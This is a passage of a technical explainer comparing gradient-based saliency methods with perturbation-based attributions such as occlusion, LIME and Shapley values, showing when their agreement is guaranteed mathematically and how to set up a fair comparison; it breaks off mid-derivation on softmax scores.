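# Whether gradient-based visual explanations agree with perturbation-based local explanations, and what agreement establishes

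## The two kinds of explanation and what each one measures

Gradient-based visual explanations and perturbation-based local explanations are two families of methods for finding out what a neural network responds to. Much of the work on both concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and output a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The classifier computes its scores through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a photograph scored high for "greyhound". Gradient-based methods use calculus to work out how a score would change if the pixels changed by a tiny amount. Perturbation-based methods cover or alter parts of the picture, run the network again and record the new score.

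Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, sorts the methods the same way and points to a practical trade-off. Perturbation methods only need to query the model, so they work on any model. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals but usually take much less computation.

Every method in either family explains one number, called the *target*. The target is usually a *class score*, or logit, which is the network's output for a class before a last step (the softmax) turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "greyhound" can rise just because the scores of other classes fell, which is why *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score when synthesising images to represent a class. The target can also be the activation of a *hidden unit*, which is one neuron or channel in an intermediate layer.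 The network computes this activation from the input and passes it to later layers.

An *attribution* is a list of scores, one per input feature, for how much each feature mattered to the target at one input. A feature may be a single pixel or a patch of the image. Below, $f(x)$ is the target at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and $\phi_i$ is the score a method assigns to feature $i$.

Two attributions of the same photograph can differ because they have different targets. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture of a car. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the most active channel in the top convolutional layer. The channel responded to the text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

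### Sensitivity, contribution and the preferred input

People often conflate at least three questions when they ask what a network is responding to. One is which pixels the class score is *sensitive* to, meaning how fast the score would change per unit change in each pixel. Another is which parts of the image *account for* the score, compared with an image without those parts. A third is what input would most excite a given unit, whether or not such a photograph exists.

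*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) separates sensitivity from contribution with a toy model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, whatever the sums invested. If someone puts 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the total and the second 10,000, so the first ranks higher by contribution even though the second ranks higher by sensitivity. Both rankings are correct, but sensitivities are useful for deciding where to invest one more unit of money, and contributions for explaining where the total came from.

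Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global". These terms are a little confusing, because "local explanation" more commonly means an explanation of a single prediction, and both kinds of score are local in that sense. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) keeps their vocabulary and concludes that the two kinds should be compared separately because they capture different aspects of a model. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows why this matters, using a regression problem with known effects. Two pure sensitivity methods gave a score close to one to each of three features with a linear effect, regardless of the feature's value in the case being explained. The scores gave the right slope but did not show how much each feature contributed to the individual prediction.

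The remaining question, about the most exciting input, calls for an *optimised image*, which is a picture synthesised by gradient ascent. An algorithm starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises a chosen unit's activation, until the unit is about as active as the procedure can make it. The result is a picture of what excites the unit rather than a list of scores. Simonyan and colleagues presented an optimised image and a gradient heat map in the same paper, and pointed out that only the heat map is specific to a given image.

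### Methods that follow the gradient

**Plain gradient.** The score of each feature is the partial derivative of the target with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The reasoning starts from a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the weights $w$ show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights are the partial derivatives. A single backward pass through the network computes them all. To draw a *saliency map*, a heat map over the pixels, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it.

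**SmoothGrad.** Maps of the plain gradient tend to look like noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered a reason. They moved an image a tiny distance, so small that a person sees no change and the classifier's answer stays correct, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives swung sharply. If the slope at a point is that erratic, a local average should be more meaningful, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

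$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The maps looked best with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 samples brought little visible improvement. The resulting map still measures sensitivity, but over a small region. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth to check the maps against, so they judged them by eye, and they allowed that the sharpening might have a cause other than the one they proposed.

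**Gradient times input.** Multiplying the derivative by the feature's own value turns a slope into an estimated amount:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input goes to zero. This assumes that the slope at $x$ stays the same all the way to zero. In a linear model the assumption is true, and the score is exactly the feature's contribution. The method therefore uses zero as the *baseline*, the value that stands for a feature's absence, although the user never chose it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will produce a map that never highlights the ball.

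**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the baseline explicit and stop trusting the slope at one point. Choose a baseline input $x'$, often a black image. Move in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, compute the gradient at every step, average, and multiply by the distance each feature has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

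The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so they measure contribution in a much stronger sense than gradient times input does. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

### Methods that alter the input

**Occlusion.** Replace one feature by its baseline value, run the network, and record the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

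Zeiler and Fergus introduced the version of occlusion that covers part of the image with a grey square. The drop in the model's output is measured directly, without approximation, but it is the effect of removing that part while the rest of the image stays. The result therefore depends heavily on how much is removed at a time. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with patches of several sizes, only the larger patches produced maps that emphasized the main subject.

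**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It removes many features at once, at random, and then uses regression to estimate the effect of each. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version as follows.

1. An algorithm divides the image into $d$ *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour.
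2. For each of $n$ new images (1,000 by default), LIME flips a fair coin for every superpixel. Heads, and the patch stays as it is; tails, and the patch's mean colour fills it. Write $z_{kj} = 1$ if patch $j$ is on in image $k$, and 0 if it is off.
3. The network scores each new image, giving $y_k$.
4. Each image receives a weight $\pi_k$, which is larger the more superpixels are still on.
5. LIME fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares, in effect minimising

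$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \Big(y_k - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{kj}\Big)^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$, and the software usually highlights the five patches with the largest positive coefficients. The default implementation also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect with 1,000 images and a hundred patches or fewer. If all the weights are equal and $n$ is large, the coefficient is the average target over images in which the patch is on, minus the average over images in which it is off.

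**Shapley values.** These come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their real values one after another, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the target at the moment it comes in. Since the credit depends on who came before, repeat this for every possible order and average. With $N$ for the full set of features, and $v(S)$ for the target when the features in $S$ have their real values and all others their baseline values, the average comes to

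$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede feature $i$ in a random order. Shapley values are complete in the same way as integrated gradients. Calculating them exactly requires $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed Shapley values as a common standard for attribution, under the name SHAP, and ways to estimate them. One of these, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to randomly masked inputs much as LIME does, but weights those inputs differently.

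### One example by hand

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a tiny network that is small enough to run every one of these methods on paper. It computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$$

Suppose a detector outputs 0 when neither of two wheels is present and 1 when one or both are. Adding the second wheel doesn't change the result because the output is already at its ceiling, which is called *saturation*. The input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$.

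At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so the function is flat there and the plain gradient is 0 for both features. Gradient times input is therefore $1 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad is also approximately 0, since noise of 10 to 20 per cent almost never brings the sum below 1. Occlusion gives 0 for the first feature, because $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,1)$ are both 1, and by symmetry 0 for the second.

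Integrated gradients follows the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. On the first half of the path, the sum is below 1 and the derivative with respect to each feature is 1. On the second half, the derivative is 0. The average derivative is therefore 0.5, and each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

Shapley values average each feature's credit over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the target from 0 to 1 and gets a credit of 1. If it is added second, the target is already at 1 and it gets 0. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, and $x_2$ gets the same value.

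Here LIME gives equal weight to the four possible altered inputs. The target is 0 when both features are off and 1 otherwise. The average target is 1 when $x_1$ is on and 0.5 when it is off, so the coefficient for $x_1$ is the difference, 0.5.

The table gives these results alongside those for a second function, $x_1 x_2$, which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example. Its output rises only when both features are present.

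| Method | Family | Scores for $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | Scores for $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | about 0, 0 | about 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | Perturbation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | Perturbation | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
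| Shapley values | Perturbation | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Occlusion, a perturbation method, agrees with the plain gradient, while integrated gradients, a gradient method, agrees with LIME and Shapley values. The results differ because the methods use different inputs. Occlusion and the plain gradient use only inputs in which at least one feature is fully present, and the first function is flat on all of those. The methods that arrive at 0.5 also use inputs in which both features are weak or missing, where the function rises. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) generalises this point by showing that eight popular methods, four from each family, all fit a linear function to the network and differ only in the *neighbourhood* of altered inputs over which they fit it and in how they measure the error.

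The choice of neighbourhood can even move a single method from one group to the other. The 0.5 for LIME above assumed equal weights. Garreau and Mardaoui give the formula for LIME's default weights, and with only two features it assigns the input $(0,0)$ a weight of about 0.0003, against 1 for the intact input. Only $(0,0)$ reveals the effect, so when it has almost no weight in the regression, the coefficients fall from 0.5 to about 0.001. This hardly arises on a real photograph with, say, 72 superpixels, because nearly every random image has close to half its patches off and so gets a similar weight. But readers who see only the name "LIME" on a figure would not guess that the result can depend so much on this setting.

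The top-left part of the table shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose an analyst runs the plain gradient, then checks it with occlusion, a method from the other family. The results match perfectly, and the analyst would naturally conclude that neither feature matters. That conclusion is false, because removing both features takes the target from 1 to 0, so together they account for all of it. Both results are still correct, since no small change and no single removal affects the target.

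The methods that return 0.5 avoid this mistake, but they give the same scores to a function for which either feature suffices as to one that needs both. Occlusion distinguishes the two functions, giving each feature a score of 0 when either suffices and 1 when both are needed. A list with one number per feature can't separately record how features act together, so each method has to include the joint effect in the individual scores or leave it out.

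Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always match on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which determines the output. Shapley values give half to each input. They remark that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what further fact about the function would settle the choice.

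### Why people compare them

We can check descriptions of a toy function against all its values to see which one leaves something out, but a real classifier has no such ground truth, and Molnar calls this lack the big issue with all of these methods. A heat map that highlights the dog may look convincing because the network used the dog, or because people expect it to have done so. A natural response is to compare methods. If a calculation from derivatives and an experiment with a grey square both pick out the same region, it would seem unlikely that both are wrong, much as two witnesses who have never met are more believable when their stories match. Molnar accordingly advises practitioners to validate explanations with multiple methods.

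Researchers have treated agreement between the two kinds of explanation as validation for about as long as the methods have existed. Zeiler and Fergus pictured what their network's channels respond to by projecting a channel's activity back into pixel space, a technique closely related to the gradient. On three test images, they then covered the region that appeared in the projection, and the channel's activity fell sharply. They concluded that the projection was genuine and that the paper's other visualisations were valid too, including those for channels they had not tested this way. The test does show that the covered region mattered to that channel on those images, but three images are too few to support the assumption about the rest of the network that the wider conclusion requires.

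Much of the later literature makes a version of the same argument, usually with more images and a numerical score for the match. Whether the argument is sound depends on how closely the two kinds of explanation agree on trained networks, and on what their agreement establishes about the network.

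## Which pairs of methods agree by construction

Researchers have proved that some pairs of gradient-based and perturbation-based methods give the same scores on practically any network, trained or untrained. When such a pair agrees, the agreement follows from the mathematics and provides no information about the classifier. Comparing two methods is a test only if their results could have differed, so the first step is to find out which pairs must agree, and under what conditions.

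### SmoothGrad and a linear fit with the same noise

The clearest guarantee of agreement comes from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They compared SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME that they named C-LIME (Continuous LIME). Ordinary LIME switches superpixels on and off, while C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to every feature. It records the network's output for each noisy copy and fits a linear function to the results by least squares, with equal weights and no penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores. C-LIME is a perturbation method because it only queries the network's output, whereas SmoothGrad averages the gradients at the noisy copies.

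Let $a$ be a noisy copy of $x$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with centre $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. As the number of copies grows, both methods converge to the same scores:

$$\phi = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$ is the list of each feature's covariance with the target. If the noise is independent across features with variance $\sigma^2$, the score of feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$.

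For C-LIME, this is the standard regression formula: the slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, which in one dimension is an integration by parts. The Gaussian density $p(a)$ has the derivative $p'(a) = -(a-x)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a-x)\,f(a)\,p(a)\,da = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

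The average slope of a function over a Gaussian distribution of inputs equals the slope of a single line fitted to the function's values over that distribution. This holds regardless of what the network has learned.

For the lemma to hold, Agarwal and colleagues require the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere and to have a finite average size. Strictly speaking, these conditions are too weak. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x$ and is flat on either side meets them. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0, but a line fitted to noisy samples has a slope of about 0.4 when $\sigma = 1$. The function must also be continuous, in the sense that adding up its slopes recovers its values. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but decision trees do not.

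The saturating function from the previous section, $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1,1)$, illustrates the theorem. Each derivative is 1 when the sum is below 1 and 0 when it is above, so SmoothGrad's expected score is the probability that the noise pushes the sum below 1. The noisy sum has mean 2 and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma = 1$, the threshold is 0.71 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is about 0.24. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is about seven standard deviations below, and the probability is effectively 0. C-LIME gives the same score as SmoothGrad at each noise level. Ordinary LIME with equal weights gave 0.5, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

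The theorem is about averages over infinitely many copies. For a finite number $n$, Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad comes within $\epsilon$ of its limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n \geq C\left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $G$ is the largest size of the gradient and $C$ is a constant. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of features $d$. The corresponding bound for C-LIME grows in proportion to $d \ln(d/\delta)$, and it also increases when the noise is very small or very large.

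In practice, the two methods converged with far fewer noisy copies than the bound suggests. Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks on a synthetic dataset with 2 features, bankruptcy records of Polish companies with 15, and online shopping sessions with 11. About 100 noisy copies were enough for the scores to match on all three. Smaller noise made the scores converge faster, contrary to the bound, and the team suspects this is because its proof is a worst-case analysis. Convergence was slower for a less accurate version of the bankruptcy network.

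Agreement is much harder to reach on images. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and least squares needs at least that many copies to determine a coefficient for each. Someone who ran C-LIME on raw pixels with LIME's default of 1,000 copies would probably find a mismatch with SmoothGrad, but it would be due entirely to sampling and wouldn't be evidence about the network.

Small changes to C-LIME don't make the comparison more independent either. For example, adding a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the coefficients changes the formula to $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. With independent noise of equal variance, this multiplies every score by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$ without changing their ranking. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad's expected scores change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input, and the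 same bound then holds automatically for C-LIME. Finding that both maps are stable is therefore no more informative than finding that one is.

As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad and the coefficients of the linear fit both approach the plain gradient. For this reason, *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) describes a LIME-style fit without a penalty as an estimator of the local gradient. An analyst who checks a saliency map against a linear fit under tiny continuous noise is therefore comparing a derivative with a numerical estimate of the same derivative.

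### LIME and integrated gradients

The version of LIME that people actually use on images has a guarantee too, but a conditional one. Garreau and Mardaoui first worked out what LIME returns for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_u w_u x_u$, where $u$ runs over the pixels. Let $J_j$ be the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, and $x'$ the image in which every superpixel has its replacement colour. The coefficient of superpixel $j$ is

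$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} w_u\,(x_u - x'_u)$$

For a linear model $f$, $\beta_j$ is each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its baseline, summed over superpixel $j$. Each altered image has a switch $z_j$ for every superpixel, set to 1 or 0. Turning on superpixel $j$ changes its pixels from $x'_u$ to $x_u$, which adds $\beta_j$ to the model's output, so the regression target is $f(x') + \sum_j z_j \beta_j$. This is a linear function of the switches, so LIME's regression fits it exactly, however it weights the altered images.

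Integrated gradients gives each pixel of a linear model the score $w_u(x_u - x'_u)$, because the slope is the same everywhere along the path. Summing these scores over a superpixel gives $\beta_j$ again, so LIME and integrated gradients must agree on a linear model.

A real classifier isn't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui replace it with a linear approximation. The slope at the original image would be a poor choice, because the network may be saturated there. They use $g_u$, the slope for pixel $u$ averaged along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, just as integrated gradients does. Putting $g_u$ in place of $w_u$ gives

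$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - x'_u)\, g_u$$

Each term of the sum is the integrated gradient of one pixel, so LIME's coefficient for the superpixel is approximately the total of its pixels' integrated gradients. The only approximation is replacing the network with a linear function, and on real classifiers the two methods overlap only partially.

The derivation requires both methods to use the same baseline. By default, LIME fills a patch with its mean colour, while many users run integrated gradients against a black image. The approximation doesn't apply to that combination. If both methods use the mean colour, a patch of uniform colour is identical to its replacement. Both must then give the patch a score of 0, even if the network relies on it heavily, so their agreement is not evidence about its importance.

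The link does not hold for models whose output changes only in jumps. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into groups by a series of thresholds and assigns a constant to each group. The forest's output is therefore flat between thresholds, and its gradient is 0 wherever it exists. Integrated gradients gives 0 for every pixel, but LIME can still give large coefficients, because switching a patch off can move the input across a threshold. Garreau and Mardaoui also analyse a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are bright enough, and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies within a single superpixel, LIME with black filling correctly gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and every other superpixel 0, whereas the gradients are all 0.

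A neural network's output is usually continuous, but it can rise steeply. Garreau and Mardaoui computed the average slope from 20 steps, which can miss a rise that takes up less than a twentieth of the path. The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so an analyst can detect this error by comparing the sum of the computed scores with that difference.

### Additive effects force agreement

The match is also exact when the target is a sum of separate terms, one for each superpixel, even if each term is nonlinear. Switching a superpixel on or off changes only its own term, so the target is still linear in the switches, and LIME, occlusion and Shapley values all return the change in that term. Integrated gradients summed over the superpixel give the same value if the term is continuous, because integrating its gradient along the path gives its total change.

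These methods can disagree when patches *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. For a target that multiplies $p$ features together, each with value 1 and baseline 0, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature $1/p$, while LIME with equal weights gives $1/2^{p-1}$. Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same LIME value for their shape detector when the shape is split among $p$ superpixels. For six features, the scores are 0.17 and 0.03. All six features tie under every method, so a comparison of rankings would show perfect agreement even though the scores differ by a factor of more than five.

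With two features, the results for this product coincide at 0.5. This is one reason to be careful with the toy examples in the previous section, where the matches were guaranteed. Equal-weight LIME and Shapley values always coincide with only two features. Integrated gradients had to give each feature 0.5 in those examples because the features were interchangeable and the scores had to add up to 1.

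Idé and Abe prove that integrated gradients, when averaged over baselines drawn from the data distribution, equal the corresponding Shapley values up to second order. The two therefore match on any function made only of constants, linear terms, squares and products of two features. The proof also covers a single fixed baseline, which is a special case of the distribution.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree when the function has terms above second order. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of $2/3$ and $x_2$ a score of $1/3$, whereas Shapley values give $1/2$ to each. The methods can also disagree when the function has a crease, which is why they differed on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ in the previous section. Shapley values also use the input with $x_2$ removed, $(1,0)$, which lies across the crease at $x_1 = x_2$, where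 the second-order expansion no longer holds. Many image classifiers consist of linear pieces joined at a huge number of such creases, so the second-order result is a weaker guarantee of agreement for them than it seems.

The tabular version of LIME can depart from the gradient even when the model is linear, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer*. This version divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, with equal shares of the training data. The regression then uses only whether an altered value lies in the same bin as the original. In one experiment, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect. LIME's coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although the model's slopes for the two features are equal in size. When they changed the neighbourhood width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$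 vanished.

Each coefficient compares the target inside the bin with the target outside it. If the weighted average of the feature is the same inside and outside, the comparison is zero no matter how steep the slope is. A small further change in the width would reverse the sign. So the guarantee for linear models that holds for superpixels does not automatically carry over to tabular data.

### One scheme for eight methods

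Han and colleagues put these pairwise results into a common scheme, which they call *local function approximation*. Choose a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of random alterations $\xi$ to the input, and choose a loss $\ell$ that measures how far a simple function $g$ is from the network $f$ on the altered inputs. The explanation is the simple function with the smallest average loss:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

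For all eight methods, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear functions and the scores are the coefficients of $g^*$. Some methods use the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and others use the squared difference between their gradients. In the second case, $g$ has a constant gradient because it is linear, and the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients of $f$ is their mean. Under Gaussian noise, this mean is SmoothGrad.

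| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear function has to match | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients | Sensitivity |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients | Sensitivity |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs | Sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | Whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Gradients | Contribution |
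| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Whole input multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients | Contribution |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drop in output | Contribution |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with more weight near the original | Outputs | Contribution |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | Contribution |

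The last column follows from what each method returns for a linear model $w^\top x$. Methods that add noise return the weights $w$. Methods that multiply each feature by a number, which may be 0 or 1, return each weight times its feature's value, because their linear function takes the multipliers as inputs instead of the features. Both inputs were 1 in the toy examples, so multiplying by the input made no difference there.

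Han and colleagues then prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* for explanations. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ achieves over all inputs. If an explanation $g^*$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood around $x$, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. This is because the largest error of $g^*$ over all inputs is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ by definition, and a neighbourhood can stretch from $x$ to the input where that error occurs.

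The plain gradient of the saturating function is zero at $(1,1)$. The constant approximation it gives is exact near that point but predicts 1 at $(0,0)$, where the true value is 0. Even the best linear function is off by 0.25 somewhere on the square with opposite corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

The theorem guarantees a large error at some input, but that input could be a meaningless pattern of pixels far from any photograph. It doesn't show that two particular methods will disagree on a particular image. If the network is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. It does establish that we can't ask which explanation is best without first saying which inputs it should hold for.

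### The methods cluster by what they measure

Han and colleagues used tabular data to test the scheme's predictions about which scores should be similar. One dataset had 20 features of countries and their life expectancy, and the other had 24 features of applications for home-equity credit. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, applied all eight methods except C-LIME to 100 test cases, and measured the distances between the scores.

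The methods formed two clusters based on whether they measure sensitivity or contribution, not whether they use gradients or perturbations. SmoothGrad resembled the plain gradient, while LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion resembled integrated gradients and gradient times input. The same pattern appeared across the datasets, the models and two measures of distance.

This experiment supports the split between clusters better than it supports agreement within them. The neural networks predicted little better than the linear models. On the life-expectancy data, the test error was $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$ for linear regression and between $8.1$ and $8.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the networks. On the credit data, logistic regression was 74 per cent accurate and every network 75 per cent. If the networks had learned something close to a linear function, all the contribution methods were bound to give similar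 scores. We can't assume they would on a deep image classifier.

A method's cluster also affects how it scores on any test that uses perturbations to pick the better method. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Each cluster did best under its own kind of alteration. Methods from the contribution cluster did best when features were set to zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added.

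For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend the methods that add noise, because they hold that an explanation of a linear model should return its weights. They present this as a sanity check, but the test already favours sensitivity, so their recommendation suits readers who want each feature's slope rather than its contribution.

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of a late convolutional layer, then adds the channels up into a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation modifies the backward pass to discard negative signals. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back by special rules. According to Han and colleagues, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation can produce maps that do not depend on the model, while DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation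 can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. They rely on earlier theoretical work for these claims and ran no experiments on the three methods. If the claim about identical functions is right, no theorem about the function alone could guarantee that DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation agrees with perturbation methods in general, because perturbation methods depend only on outputs and must treat two such networks alike.

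### Choosing a pair that can fail

The table sorts common pairs of methods by the conditions that guarantee they agree. It assumes that both methods explain the same target and use enough samples, and that integrated gradients attributions are summed within each patch the other method uses.

| Pair | What guarantees a match |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME, same noise | Any continuous network |
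| Plain gradient and a linear fit under tiny noise | Any network that is smooth around the input |
| Integrated gradients and LIME on superpixels, same baseline | Effects of the patches add up |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion, same baseline | Effects of the patches add up |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values, same baseline | Effects add up, or interact only through products of two features |
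| Gradient times input and occlusion with zero | The target follows a straight line as each feature alone goes to zero |
| Plain gradient or SmoothGrad with LIME, SHAP or occlusion | Nothing general; they can differ even on a linear model |
| Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation with any perturbation method | No known guarantee |

The top two pairs are useful for checking software, since a mismatch points to a bug or too few samples. A saliency map and LIME, however, may disagree only because the saliency map gives slopes and LIME gives amounts.

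Comparing integrated gradients with LIME or KernelSHAP, using the same superpixels and the same filling, is a better test of the network. All three methods measure contribution, but they could easily disagree on a network with strong interactions. An analyst can check for interactions by removing random groups of patches, from small groups up to the whole image, and comparing each group's joint effect on the target with the sum of its patches' separate effects. If the two are nearly equal at every group size, the effects add up and the methods had little room to disagree.

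## Setting up and scoring a fair comparison

When integrated gradients and LIME rank the parts of an image differently, the cause may be the network, or one analysis may have explained a probability and the other a class score. Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that both methods share a baseline, a path, a perturbation distribution and a value function (the rule for computing the target when some features are absent). No pair from different families can meet that condition in full. For example, integrated gradients follows a path, whereas LIME draws random masks. Meeting the condition in full would not help anyway, because methods that shared every choice would have to agree.

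A workable comparison fixes the choices that define the question but lets the methods use different intermediate inputs to answer it. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, similarly notes that comparisons usually fix whether an explanation covers one prediction or the whole model, and whether scores belong to single features or to groups. How a method masks features and handles interactions may still vary.

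### Step 1: explain the same number

A fair comparison uses one class throughout, usually the one the network ranks first on the original image, and records that class's output for every altered image, even when an alteration makes another class rank first. It must also specify whether that output is the class score or the probability, because standard tools differ. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score for their saliency maps, whereas LIME on images normally records the probability. Grad-CAM is defined with class scores, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities (*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, 2023).

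They also derived how far apart the two can be. Write $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $y_i$ for its probability. The slope of the probability of class $c$ with respect to a feature $x$ is

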